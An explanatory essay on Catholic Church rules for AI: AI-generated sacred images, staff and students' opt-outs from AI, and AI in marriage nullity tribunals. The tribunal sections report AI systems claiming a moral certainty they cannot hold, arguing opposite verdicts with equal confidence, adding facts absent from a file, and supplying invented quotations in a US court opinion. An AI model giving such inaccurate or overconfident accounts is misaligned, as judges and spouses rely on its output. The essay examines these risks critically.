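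Bishops already have wide power over sacred images, and could have an AI-generated altarpiece they disliked removed without any new canon. The Second Vatican Council told them to remove works that are mediocre or that offend against faith or piety, and to consult a diocesan commission on sacred art. Bishops have used this kind of authority against human artists. In 1951 the bishop of Annecy ordered Germaine Richier's gaunt, faceless crucifix removed from the altar at Assy, though it later returned.

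In 1563 the Council of Trent forbade anyone to put an unusual image in a church without the bishop's approval. The 1917 Code kept this rule and also required Church review of printed sacred images. The present Code contains neither requirement, so if Leo required prior approval for AI images, he would be reviving an old rule. The Eastern Catholic code leaves the display of icons to each Church's own law.

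### A ban, prior approval or a label

| | Ban on AI images in worship | Prior approval by the bishop | Labelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed leaflet | Forbidden in a worship aid for Mass; allowed in a handout for a class | Allowed once the diocese has checked the picture | Allowed with a credit line |
| Website picture | Allowed, unless the rule also covers online worship | Allowed once the diocese has checked the picture | Allowed with a caption |
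| Permanent altarpiece | Forbidden | The bishop decides, ideally after hearing experts | Allowed, with a plaque or a note in the parish records |

Prior approval suits altarpieces, because a parish orders one perhaps once in fifty years and a commission has time to review the design. But reviewing a leaflet picture from every parish each Sunday would overwhelm an office that may consist of one priest and a part-time secretary.

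Labeling an image as AI-generated works well on a leaflet or a website, where a reader who dislikes the picture can skip it. A label helps much less with an altarpiece. Many parishioners in Novolukoml already knew that theirs was AI-generated, and they would still have to face it every Sunday if a plaque were added.

A ban is the clearest of the three, but it needs a definition of an AI image. A painter might copy an AI sketch onto canvas by hand, or a restorer might use software to suggest what a damaged fresco once showed. The Novolukoml image also involved a designer and a photographer. A sensible ban would cover images whose figures and faces come mainly from a generator, and leave restoration to the experts mentioned in canon 1216. It would also have to cover images supplied by publishers, since many parishes buy their worship aids ready-made. A diocese could ask each supplier to state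 in the contract whether it uses AI images.

Bishops could reasonably combine these rules by banning AI images from permanent display and veneration in churches and requiring labels on AI images in print and online. Worship aids are the hardest to classify, because people hold them during Mass but throw them away afterwards. A label is probably enough for them, although Leo told the artists that the Church "has never considered art to be merely decorative".

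Sacred images should not be judged by accuracy of likeness. Narjara reports that in Aracaju, AI must depict a person's appearance truthfully. That rule is good for pictures of a living bishop but useless for Mary, since nobody knows what she looked like.

A parish that cannot afford an artist can illustrate most of its leaflets without an AI image generator. The Metropolitan Museum in New York and the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, among others, let anyone download and print high-quality photographs of thousands of old paintings for free, and both collections include many Nativities.

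## Church employees and students who do not want to use AI

An employee whose pastor tells her to generate a picture with AI for a leaflet has less choice than a parishioner who dislikes the picture and can ignore it. In August The Pillar asked whether employees, students and others in Catholic institutions have a right to opt out when the institution uses AI for teaching, assessment, training or services. It expected that Church authorities would have to decide whether they can require staff and officeholders to work with language models, and whether they will penalise people whose productivity "proceeds at a more human rate" without them.

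These people are in different legal positions. A payroll clerk has a contract and, in most countries, the protection of labour law. A chancellor or a pastor holds a Church office, and under canon 193 a superior needs a grave cause, or for some offices a just cause, to remove him. Priests also owe their bishop obedience under canon 273, so a bishop could probably order his pastors to file their accounts through an AI product. A twelve-year-old pupil has neither a contract nor an office, and most objections will come from her parents.

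### Leo and earlier popes on work

*Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) reports that *Magnifica humanitas* teaches that AI should remain subordinate to human judgment, conscience and responsibility. Leo has not asked Catholics to give up AI, and he acknowledges its benefits, though the mention of conscience may appeal to employees who object to using it. Michael Naughton, who directs the Center for Catholic Studies at the University of St. Thomas, told Business Insider that anyone who takes Leo to mean "I don't have to use it" at work is "probably going down the wrong alley". Naughton thinks Leo is asking whether AI advances or diminishes human agency.

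How much an employee still decides when using AI depends on the job. A translator who checks a machine's draft against the original still makes every decision that matters, while a clerk who approves sixty drafts an hour makes hardly any, even if her employer describes her as the human in charge.

Older Church teaching offers more support to someone who objects to using AI. In no. 6 of *Laborem exercens*, his 1981 encyclical on work, John Paul II wrote that work is for man, not man for work. The workers' rights listed in no. 301 of the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church*, a summary that the Holy See published in 2004, include the right to work "without suffering any affront to one's conscience or personal dignity", as quoted in the USCCB's *Protecting Workers and Promoting the Dignity of Work* (2016).

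It is hard to show that using a chatbot violates anyone's conscience. Popes have defended conscientious objection most firmly for doctors and nurses who refuse to take part in abortion or euthanasia, which the Church considers gravely wrong in every case. The Church does not consider AI wrong in itself, so a Catholic who refuses to use it is following her own judgment about a tool that the pope permits. Catholic teaching still protects her to some extent, since it holds that nobody should be forced to act against conscience, but an employer can more easily argue that other people's needs outweigh her objection.

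Workers who are slower without AI have better support in Church teaching. *Antiqua et nova* warns that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed and demands of machines (no. 67), and says it must never reduce them to "cogs in a machine". Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* quoted that line to employers in April. On pay, however, the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* says that a fair wage takes account of each person's needs and contributions, and it also mentions productivity (no. 2434). A Church employer may therefore pay a faster worker more, as long as the slower one can still live decently.

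### Canons 231 and 1286

Canon 231 of the Vatican's Code of Canon Law deals directly with lay employees. It covers lay people who devote themselves, permanently or for a time, to "special service of the Church". They must get the training their function requires and carry out that function "conscientiously, eagerly, and diligently". In return, they have a right to decent pay for themselves and their families, and to social security and health benefits. Canon 409 of the Eastern code, available in IntraText's *CCEO*, is nearly identical.

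An employer could cite the duty of training against someone who refuses to use AI. If a diocese now answers its mail with a chatbot, training on it is arguably part of learning the job. But the canon requires only the training that people need to do their work properly, and a secretary who has answered letters properly for twenty years can fairly reply that she already has it. The canon's word "conscientiously" does not help her much, because it refers to the care she takes in her work and not to her moral objections.

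Canon 1286 requires the people who manage Church property to carefully observe civil labour law "according to the principles handed on by the Church" and to pay employees a just and decent wage. Unlike canon 231, it protects every employee, including non-Catholics. The canon lawyer Morrisey (2011), in *Canon Law*, writes that just wages belong more to moral theology and social teaching than to canon law, but that canon 1286 applies both civil law and Church teaching to the employer.

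An employee could argue that the right in the *Compendium* is one of the "principles" in canon 1286, and that her employer must therefore respect her conscience. The argument is reasonable, but a bishop could answer that a general principle does not settle whether he must excuse her from using a particular piece of software. Neither canon mentions tools, working speed or refusal, and neither forbids a diocese to dismiss someone for being slow, if civil law allows it and the diocese has paid her properly. Canon 212 does entitle Catholics to make their needs and opinions known to their pastors, and she would be wise to do so before refusing anything.

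### The labour office seminar of March 2026

The Holy See has a labour office, known by its Italian initials as ULSA, which deals with the working conditions of Vatican staff. On 2 March 2026, ULSA and the Secretariat for the Economy held a morning seminar on AI in Rome. Leo knew of the seminar beforehand. Giribaldi's *Vatican Hosts Seminar on AI and Ethics* reports that Leo had "appreciated and encouraged" it and hoped for deeper awareness of the subject.

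The Labor Office of the Apostolic See (ULSA) would be the obvious Vatican office to discuss whether staff may refuse AI. Vatican City State's official account of its seminar, *Seminar of the Labor Office of the Apostolic See (ULSA)* (2026), mentions no such discussion. Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, came closest to discussing staff when he told people who use AI inside organisations to resist sharing every kind of data with it, because that exposes the institution to "shadow AI". He also warned against "cognitive off-loading", or letting software do one's thinking. Of the other two speakers, Corrado Giustozzi, who teaches cybersecurity, explained how bias gets into algorithms, and the Franciscan Paolo Benanti talked about the power that technology companies keep over devices people think they own.

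Tighe worried mainly about employees who use AI too eagerly. His warning about off-loading could also support employees who don't want to use it, but nobody is reported to have drawn that conclusion.

The seminar ended with hopes for another meeting, but the Governorate of Vatican City State lists no second seminar among its AI news. No staff rule seems to have followed either, and the Governorate's AI decree gives workers no right to refuse to use AI. There is no sign that the seminar led to the 5 May conference at the Gregorian University, Vatican City State's *The AI and the Future of Work*.

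### Opt-outs in Catholic and secular workplaces

No Catholic diocese, school, university or hospital appears to have published a rule that lets staff or students refuse to use AI, and there seems to have been no public dispute about it. This may be partly because few Catholic employers have made AI compulsory. The Archdiocese of Los Angeles says that its staff "may" use AI tools, and employees in Biloxi need a supervisor's permission to use them. Employees in either place can avoid AI without breaking the policy, but neither policy would protect them if a supervisor told them to use it.

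Some policies restrict AI in ways that happen to help people who object to it. According to The Pillar's survey, the Archdiocese of Denver forbids staff to replace personal interaction with AI in ministry, teaching or pastoral care. The Diocese of Orange allows chatbots but bars AI from replacing people in tasks that call for empathy, spiritual guidance or moral discernment. A youth minister in Denver whose boss wanted software to counsel teenagers could cite the policy to refuse, but it would not help an accountant there who objected to using AI.

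The clearest opt-outs come from secular employers in the United States. David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, is a humanist who objects to generative AI because it involves "the offloading of cognitive ability". His objection is very close to Tighe's warning. Nobody had ordered Durman to use AI, but the university was encouraging it and he feared it would become compulsory. He met the university's equal opportunity office in mid-September 2026, and on 25 September the university excused him from personally using AI in his work. Mollman reports that Durman may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it. The university may also review the arrangement as his job changes.

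Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, had obtained a similar exemption in May on religious, ethical and environmental grounds. Neither case binds other employers, a point Corporate Compliance Insights makes about Maus's. Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use*, a column written for employers, says Leo's encyclical may lead to more requests.

American law requires most employers to accommodate a sincere religious belief unless doing so causes undue hardship. The belief can be moral or ethical, and it need not match the official teaching of the person's religion. Since the Supreme Court decided *Groff v. DeJoy* in 2023, an employer that claims hardship has to show substantial increased costs in relation to its business.

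A Catholic employee may still have weaker protection at a Catholic school than at a state university. Courts apply a "ministerial exception" that bars many discrimination claims by people in key religious roles, and federal guidance extends it to teachers at religious schools and church musicians, according to Brightmine's *EEOC Clarifies Employers' Title VII Obligations for Religious Discrimination*. A separate exemption lets religious organisations favour members of their own religion. Constangy's *EEOC issues proposed updates on religious bias* calls both exemptions "giant". A Catholic school might try to use the second exemption against a secretary who asked to be excused from using AI.

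Church employees who object as a group have little more protection than those who object alone. Stinson's *AI and the Workplace* explains that US federal labour law can protect workers who raise concerns about AI together, but in 1979 the Supreme Court kept the federal labour board out of disputes between Church-run schools and their lay teachers. An employer that relied on these exemptions would be obeying civil law, but it would be harder to say that it was following "the principles handed on by the Church".

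### Students and their parents

Catholic school policies mostly try to stop students from using AI too much. The Diocese of Orlando's *AI in Catholic schools* describes a rule that treats AI work done without the teacher's approval as academic dishonesty. A student who prefers to write her own essay is already doing what most of her teachers want. Some teachers have gone back to paper and pencil, according to The Good Newsroom's *AI in the Catholic Classroom*.

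Students have less say when the school uses AI on them. Los Angeles lets teachers grade with AI as long as they remove students' identifying details. The policy, as The Pillar describes it, does not mention a right to ask for a human grader. In the European Union, the GDPR gives people a general right not to be subject to significant decisions that are fully automated, so a student there could object if software alone failed her. If a teacher also read her work, that right probably would not help.

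Parents can put more pressure on a school than their children can. Canon 226 gives them the duty and the right to educate their children, and canon 796 requires teachers to work closely with parents and listen to them willingly. These canons are a good reason for a school to offer a child another way to do an assignment that requires a chatbot, or to have a teacher reread an exam that AI has marked, though they do not let parents set the timetable. Both accommodations would take a teacher some time but would not change what the other students do.

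### A school secretary under three rules

Suppose a small diocesan school in the United States receives 40 messages a day from parents about absences, fees and lost coats. The principal tells the secretary to have an approved chatbot draft every reply, then check it and send it under her own name. The secretary refuses because she believes that parents who write to a Catholic school should hear from someone who knows their child, and that signing kind words a chatbot wrote is a small lie.

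If a school employee answers 40 messages a day and needs five minutes for each reply on her own but two with a chatbot, refusing to use it would add two hours of work a day. At $22 an hour over 180 school days, that would cost the school about $7,900 a year.

| | No opt-out | Opt-out on grounds of conscience | Opt-out for anyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secretary | Sends messages she thinks dishonest, or looks for another job | Has to explain her beliefs to her employer and wait for an answer | Can refuse without giving a reason, but may look slow beside colleagues |
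| School | Saves the two hours, but may lose an experienced employee | Pays for the two hours, and for the time it takes to judge her request | Pays for two hours for everyone in her position who refuses, and perhaps for unused software |
| Parents | Get faster replies, some in languages she cannot write | Wait longer, but hear from her | Get fast or slow replies depending on who is at the desk |

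A rule with no opt-out may save less time than expected. The *Academic Artificial Intelligence Policy* of Catholic schools in Baltimore requires staff to "carefully review" AI content before it goes to parents. A secretary who distrusts the chatbot may check each draft so thoroughly that she saves no time. One who has stopped caring may barely check the drafts and send a parent the wrong date for a school trip.

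If the Church lets employees and students refuse AI on grounds of conscience, someone must judge each objection. At a state university, the office that does this should not decide whether the objector's theology is correct. At a diocesan school, the decision may fall to a priest who knows that the pope allows AI, and he might wrongly refuse an objector for that reason. The rule should require only that the objector sincerely hold the belief. It should also cover a humanist who teaches chemistry, since canon 1286 protects him too.

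The money matters more here than it did in Kentucky. The expense of two hours a day is negligible for a university with 33,000 employees, but it might not be for a school with 180 pupils. Unless the secretary works alone, the school could often reduce the cost by rearranging the work. A colleague who doesn't mind the chatbot could answer the evening messages and the ones in Spanish, while the secretary took over the telephone and the front desk.

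A general opt-out lets people refuse to use AI without having their beliefs examined, so an employee who merely finds the software tedious does not have to invent a religious objection. But the school then cannot plan its staffing. If it has cut an office from three people to two because of the chatbot, and both remaining employees refuse to use it, parents will wait days for an answer.

### The employer's objection

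A principal would say that employers have always chosen their staff's tools, and that schools adopted email without asking whether the secretary approved. Tuition pays the secretary's wages, and some parents would rather spend $7,900 on a reading tutor. Her colleagues may also resent doing the work she refuses. A school also has good reason to want its staff to understand AI. Father Nate Wills of Notre Dame makes this argument about teachers in an article published by the Catholic Review.

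Wills's point supports compulsory training more than compulsory use. A teacher can learn how chatbots affect homework without using one to write her lessons, and the secretary can attend the same course.

The comparison with email is limited because email delivers words the secretary wrote, while a chatbot supplies words that she then signs. That is a good reason to let her draft replies without AI, but not much of a reason to excuse her from using software that sorts invoices, since nobody takes the result for her own words. The Church also regularly asks governments to exempt Catholic doctors and nurses from work that offends their consciences, so a diocese would look inconsistent if it refused even to hear its own secretary's objection. The school would still lose the two hours, and in a one-person office the principal may sometimes have to say no.

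For most Church employers, the conscience rule with Kentucky's limits is the best of the three. The employee need not use generative AI personally, but she still works with people who do, and the employer reviews the arrangement when her job changes. The rule also needs a clause on speed, because an employee who exercises her right to refuse AI will lose her job if the school sets her target by the pace of a colleague with a chatbot. The principal could instead judge her by whether parents get a correct answer by the next school day. She can meet that standard, since forty replies at five minutes each take three hours and twenty minutes.

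A bishop could put all this into his employee handbook without waiting for Rome. If Leo wanted it to apply everywhere, canon 1286 would be a better place for it than canon 231, because canon 1286 covers employees of any religion or none.

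## Marriage tribunals

According to The Pillar, tribunals are where dioceses are most likely to use language models day to day, because tribunal staff write so much. Most tribunal cases concern marriage. Catholic teaching holds that a civil divorce does not end a valid marriage, so a divorced Catholic who wants to marry again in church usually has to ask a tribunal whether the first marriage was valid. The judges look for something that was wrong at the time of the wedding. For example, one spouse may have deceived the other about a serious matter, or married intending to divorce if things went badly.

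### A nullity case from petition to appeal

The main rules for marriage tribunals are in the Code of Canon Law and *Dignitas connubii* ("The dignity of marriage"), a 2005 instruction from the Holy See. Pope Francis changed some of these rules in 2015. The Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome has a 123-page practice file that shows how a case proceeds. In it, Carmela Mazzini petitions a tribunal in southern Italy in June 1996.

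In a petition, one spouse sets out the facts and the reason, or ground, for thinking the marriage invalid. A chatbot could help the spouse put years of memories in order, but it could also steer their story towards a ground that courts often accept. The tribunal might not notice, since under article 121 of the instruction it may reject a petition for lack of substance only when the claim certainly has no basis. Proper questioning later would limit the damage, because the judges decide on the evidence, not the petition.

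The tribunal then sends the petition to the other spouse, the respondent, and fixes the exact question the judges will answer, which canon lawyers call the "formulation of the doubt". In Mazzini's case, the question was whether the marriage was null because of "error fraudulently imposed" on her. AI could translate the papers for a respondent abroad, but if the translation misstated the ground for nullity, he would be responding to a claim the petitioner had not made.

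Next, a judge or a deputy called an auditor questions the spouses and witnesses one at a time, while a notary records the answers. Mazzini testified in March 1997, more than eight months after her petition. In some cases a psychologist also writes a report. AI would probably be most useful at this stage for transcription, and the Archdiocese of Denver already permits its staff to use Microsoft's Copilot for this, according to The Pillar's survey. But a transcript that drops one "not" can reverse a witness's meaning. Canon 1569 reduces this risk by requiring the tribunal to read the record back or play the recording so that the witness can correct it before signing. For testimony in a language the judge does not know, canon 1471 requires a sworn interpreter and a record in the original language, so machine translation could only supplement them.

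Once the evidence is complete, both spouses may read it, with rare exceptions. The defender of the bond, a tribunal official who must present every reasonable argument that the marriage is valid, then writes observations, and the spouses' lawyers may reply. AI could help the defender by listing contradictions across hundreds of pages of evidence. But a defender short of time might ask it for standard objections and file them unread. Nobody would then test the case for nullity, which matters most when both spouses want an annulment.

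Three judges normally decide a case. Each brings a written opinion with reasons to a private meeting, and once they agree, one of them writes the judgment for the others to approve. AI could draft the opinions or the judgment, but if all three judges started from the same model's analysis, their opinions would not be independent.

Until 2015, a second court had to agree that a marriage was null before either spouse could remarry in church. Francis (2015), in *Mitis Iudex Dominus Iesus*, dropped this requirement and made the first judge's moral certainty sufficient. The new procedure took effect on 8 December that year, according to *A Decade of Mitis Iudex. Lights and Shadows* (2026). The spouses and the defender of the bond can still appeal to a higher local court or to the Roman Rota, the Holy See's main court of appeal. But if nobody appeals, no second court will check the judgment for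 errors such as citations of cases that do not exist.

### What moral certainty requires

Canon 1608 requires a judge to have moral certainty before declaring a marriage null. Under article 247 of *Dignitas connubii*, the judge must exclude "any prudent positive doubt" of being mistaken about the law or the facts, although the mere possibility of a mistake may remain. It is not enough for the evidence for nullity to outweigh the evidence against it. A judge who cannot reach moral certainty must rule against the petitioner.

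A doubt is prudent if there is a reason for it. If a groom's brother testifies that the groom talked of divorce on the morning of the wedding, the mere possibility that the brother is lying does not prevent moral certainty. A text message in which he asks the groom what to say would prevent it.

Judges must also reach this certainty themselves, from what the trial has proved, and weigh the evidence according to their consciences. If a program put the probability of nullity at 97%, the figure might reflect how similar cases had ended, but the judge could not learn from it whether this wife was telling the truth or whether one unexplained letter was a reason for doubt. A judge who signed because of the figure would be relying on the software without having reached certainty about the marriage.

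In *Inteligencia artificial y potestas regiminis*, Ramos-Zaga (2026) similarly argues that moral certainty is an act of personal judgement that no amount of data can produce, and that AI cannot perform it because it has no conscience. This may not convince someone who expects AI to become better than people at spotting lies. The legal argument does not depend on which is more accurate, because the Church has given the duty to a particular office-holder, who must give reasons and answer for them.

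Other recent statements also stress facts. The Canon Law Society of America's *CLSA 2024 Pre-Convention Workshop* (2024) quoted a canonist who says that procedure arrives at truth and justice through moral certainty about the facts. In January 2026 Leo told the Rota's judges that Church justice must be neither a cold application of law nor compassion detached from objective truth, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV warns Roman Rota against ‘dangerous relativisation of truth’* (2026).

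### Two AI systems and a case from Bologna

In *Intelligenza artificiale e processo di nullità matrimoniale* (2026), Mioli, an advocate of the Rota, tested two AI systems on an old case file from a tribunal in Bologna, with the names replaced. A man said he had gone through with his wedding only because he could always divorce. His two brothers, who were with him as he dressed for the ceremony, testified about his doubts. The court declared the marriage null in 2018.

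One system was Canonicus AI, a version of ChatGPT customised by Paolo Rossano Aponte, a Venezuelan priest who works as a defender of the bond in Belgium. The other was Google's NotebookLM, which answers mainly from documents the user uploads. Mioli asked both to find contradictions and gaps in the evidence, assess the lawyers' briefs, decide the case, and then argue for the opposite decision.

Canonicus AI flagged that one brother remembered the words "separation and divorce", while the other remembered only something about going different ways. It also listed seven gaps in the evidence, with questions to fill them. Both systems reached the same conclusion as the court, that the marriage was null, and Mioli found their work relevant and essentially free of invented material.

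The result is promising, but agreement on one simple case is weak evidence of accuracy, particularly since tribunals decide most cases in favour of nullity. Canonicus AI rated the defender's brief the most coherent of the three, while NotebookLM called it thin and partly based on misread facts. When Mioli asked for the opposite case, NotebookLM produced an equally confident text concluding that moral certainty was lacking. A judge who saw only one of its two texts could easily find it convincing.

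The brothers' testimony shows why a judge can't rely on a summary alone. The judges had to decide whether the man had firmly rejected a permanent marriage or was only nervous, and the difference between the brothers' words bears directly on that. The summary "Both brothers confirm that he was counting on divorce" would leave out this difference, though it would be fair enough for most purposes. A judge who reads only a summary, even an accurate one, does not comply with article 247. A judge who reads the whole file and then uses AI to look for missed contradictions still forms certainty from the evidence.

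Reading the file first would also protect judges from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation uncritically. Ramos-Zaga cites research showing that trained professionals have this bias too. A judge who has already written a provisional view can notice when the software's recommendation differs from it and reread the testimony to find out why.

Signing a judgment that AI drafted is easier to defend. Under article 249, one of the three judges writes the text and the other two approve it, so the law does not require every judge to write. It does require the writer to take the reasons from the judges' own opinions and discussion. A judge could therefore settle the reasons with colleagues, have a model turn them into a formal judgment, and check the result against the file. Asking the model to supply the reasons is much riskier, because a fluent explanation can hide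 that the judge had no reasons. In the Bologna case, Canonicus AI produced an opinion stating that it had reached moral certainty, followed by a complete judgment of 27 paragraphs. Mioli rightly calls the claim of certainty a linguistic artefact, but a tired judge could have signed the judgment.

Canonists agree that only a human may decide a case, but they disagree about how much AI may help. According to Mioli, Elena Di Bernardo, who teaches procedural law at the Lateran University in Rome, would limit AI to auxiliary tasks such as managing documents and searching precedents. Aponte would also let it compare psychological reports with testimony and draft decrees, though he advises against its general use for writing judgments. Mioli mostly agrees with Aponte, but after his own experiments he finds AI only "relatively useful" and certainly not indispensable. Neither the Rota nor the Apostolic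 Signatura, which supervises Church courts, seems to have published a position.

### Written questionnaires

Some dioceses ask spouses and witnesses to complete long questionnaires. A groom's sister who remembers only that he seemed nervous could ask a chatbot how to help him get an annulment. It might turn her memory into two paragraphs about his settled intention to exclude a permanent marriage, in wording close to that of canon law. If the groom's friend does the same, the tribunal may treat the two matching statements as corroboration. Other witnesses use AI innocently, to correct their spelling or write in a second language. A judge cannot tell these uses apart from the written answers alone, and AI-text detectors are least reliable on text that combines human and AI writing.

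Under canons 1558 to 1567, a witness comes to the tribunal, or to another place the judge chooses, and answers questions apart from the other witnesses. The judge asks how and when the witness learned each fact. Witnesses normally do not get the questions in advance (canon 1565). They must answer aloud and may not read from a text, except for figures such as accounts (canon 1566). Canon 1534 applies most of these rules to the spouses.

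A witness can still rehearse with a chatbot the night before an oral examination. But the judge can ask the sister who else was in the room, what the groom said next and why she thinks he meant divorce, and she has to answer from memory. If she says "I don't know", that is useful, and a chatbot might have edited it out.

The Pillar reports that some Vatican officials have speculated that AI could end the use of questionnaires by raising doubts about whether written testimony is authentic. It adds that ending their use would make tribunals follow procedural law more closely. The article does not name the officials, and there seems to be no published proposal for a ban on questionnaires.

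The legal point is sound, but if someone refuses to appear, canon 1528 lets the judge hear that person through somebody else, or accept a declaration made before a notary or in another lawful way. Article 161 of *Dignitas connubii* then requires precautions to ensure there is proof that the statement is authentic and complete. A form that a witness fills in at home and posts back offers little proof of either.

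Replacing questionnaires with hearings would take a lot of staff time. A tribunal that heard 120 cases a year, with five people in each and ninety minutes a person, would need 900 hours of hearings, all with a notary present. Lay auditors could do much of the questioning, and tribunals can ask each other to hear distant witnesses. *Marriage and canonical process in the digital era* (Palumbo, 2022) asks whether the time has come for remote proceedings. Video hearings would save travel, though the auditor would need to make sure the witness was not reading a chatbot's answers from the screen. A tribunal without enough staff for full hearings could keep the questionnaire as preparation and follow it with thirty minutes of questions per person, which would take 300 hours a year.

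### When AI use could undo a judgment

A spouse who thinks a judgment is wrong can appeal. A complaint of nullity is a separate remedy for a judgment so defective that it has no legal force. The defects listed in canon 1620, such as a judge without the power to judge or the denial of a spouse's right of defence, are incurable. A spouse can bring a complaint about them for ten years and can raise them as a defence at any time. The defects listed in canon 1622, such as missing reasons or signatures, are cured if nobody complains within three months of learning that the court has published the judgment.

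Neither canon mentions AI, so the effects in the table are partly a matter of interpretation.

| What happened | Likely effect on the judgment |
| --- | --- |
| The judge studied the file and used AI to improve the wording | None |
| The judge read only an AI summary | Breach of duty, but probably a matter for appeal |
| The judge signed reasons that AI had supplied, without reading the file | Disputed; void according to Ramos-Zaga |
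| AI supplied a fact that influenced the decision and that the spouses never saw | Incurably null if this denied the right of defence |
| The judgment rests on an AI transcript that no notary signed | Curable nullity, because canon 1437 makes the transcript null |
| The judgment cites an invented precedent but also gives real reasons | Valid, though open to appeal |
| A witness had AI write the answers | Valid, but serious new evidence of this could justify a new examination |

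Ramos-Zaga bases his view on canon 124, which requires a legal act to contain its essential elements. He compares a judgment that AI really decided to a wedding at which someone only pretended to consent, because both have the external forms but lack the act of will. The comparison works for a judge who signs without reading, but it is less convincing for one who skims the file and accepts the software's answer, because that judge did decide, however carelessly. Canon 1620 does not list carelessness, and reading it into the canon would let a losing spouse attack old judgments by asking how the judge had used a computer.

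He is inconsistent about who must prove the defect, placing the burden first on whoever defends the judgment and later on whoever challenges it. The second position is more plausible, since canon 124 presumes that an act is valid if its external elements are in order. The challenger would therefore need chat logs or testimony from a member of the tribunal staff.

The right of defence is a more realistic basis for a challenge. Article 241 forbids the parties, their lawyers or anyone else to give the judge information that is kept out of the case file, and AI could introduce such information without anyone intending it. In a preliminary test, Mioli gave NotebookLM a single Rota judgment to analyse, and it added a canon that the judgment never mentioned, on marrying out of fear. The addition was legally correct and harmless. But if a model analysing a psychologist's report added that the wife's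 disorder usually begins in adolescence, and the judge relied on this to conclude that she had it on her wedding day, she would have had no chance to respond to that claim.

### Secrecy and invented citations

Nullity files often describe affairs, illnesses and violence. Canon 1455 binds judges and tribunal staff to secrecy whenever disclosure could harm the parties, and always about the judges' discussions and votes. An auditor who pastes testimony into a public chatbot gives it to the company that runs the chatbot. A judge who asks the chatbot to compare three colleagues' written opinions also gives the company their votes. Under canon 1457, a judge who breaks secrecy can be removed from office. Lawyers also have a strict duty under Article 235 not to give copies of the file to anyone else, even their own clients.

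Mioli suggests either removing every reference to the parties from a file offline before uploading it, or running an open model on the tribunal's own computer without an internet connection. The second option is safer because the file never leaves the tribunal, though a small tribunal may need outside help to set it up.

Invented citations have already caused trouble in civil courts. In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix that included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. He withdrew it after a lawyer pointed out the errors. In October he told a Senate committee that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

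A Church court might take longer to discover such a mistake. The Rota publishes its judgments years later in printed volumes, largely in Latin, and few spouses could look one up. According to its replies to Mioli, Canonicus AI had no archive of full Rota judgments, and the judgment it drafted cited no specific ones. Mioli saw this as a weakness, but a user who tried to correct it by asking the system to add precedents would risk getting invented ones.

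### Delays, staffing and a minimal rule

Delay is a good reason to give tribunals some help. Under canon 1453, courts are to finish a case within a year at first instance and six months on appeal. Someone who waits three years for an answer may give up, or marry outside the Church. The Pillar describes "unrelenting pressure" on tribunals to decide quickly with limited resources. Saint Luke Institute's *Events Calendar* (2026) lists a session at the American canon lawyers' October convention on coping with vicarious trauma and reducing burnout in tribunals.

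The Pillar warns that administrators may expect AI to let staff handle more work with fewer resources, and that this pressure could affect the judges' decisions. If software halves drafting time and the tribunal doubles its caseload, each judge has less time per case for everything else, including reading testimony.

Full-time judges have time to read every case file in full. In a tribunal that decided 120 cases a year, with files as long as Mazzini's, a judge who sat on every panel would have 14,760 pages to read. At 40 pages an hour, that is 369 hours, or about nine working weeks. A parish priest who judges cases one day a week could not read that much, but he could sit on fewer panels. AI can save time on typing, indexing and formatting without doing the work that the law reserves to the judge.

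A minimal rule could have six parts:

- Every judge reads the whole file and notes a provisional view before consulting any AI analysis.
- Staff may use AI to transcribe, translate, index and compare documents, and a named person checks the results against the originals.
- The judges settle the decision and the reasons before anyone uses AI to draft the judgment, and the judge who writes it looks up every citation.
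- No judge relies on a fact that AI has added unless the spouses and the defender of the bond have had a chance to answer it.
- Nobody puts case material into a system that the tribunal does not control.
- Spouses and witnesses testify orally wherever possible. Anyone who testifies in writing states what help they had and answers follow-up questions.

Mioli thinks a circular letter from the Signatura would be enough to begin with. Aponte favours separate rules from bishops' conferences, but Mioli opposes them because they could confuse people. Mioli's view seems better for tribunals, since any case can be appealed to the Rota, whose judges should not have to learn a different AI rule for each country. Most of the six parts apply existing law, so the Signatura could probably issue them without a new papal law. Adding a question about AI to the Holy See's *Annual Report on the State and Activity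 of Tribunals*, a form for reporting on a tribunal's work, would show the Signatura which tools the courts use.

Only the pope could make a breach of these rules a new ground for voiding a judgment, and he would have good reason not to. If an undisclosed AI summary could void a judgment, the Church might no longer recognise the second marriages of people who had remarried in good faith years earlier.
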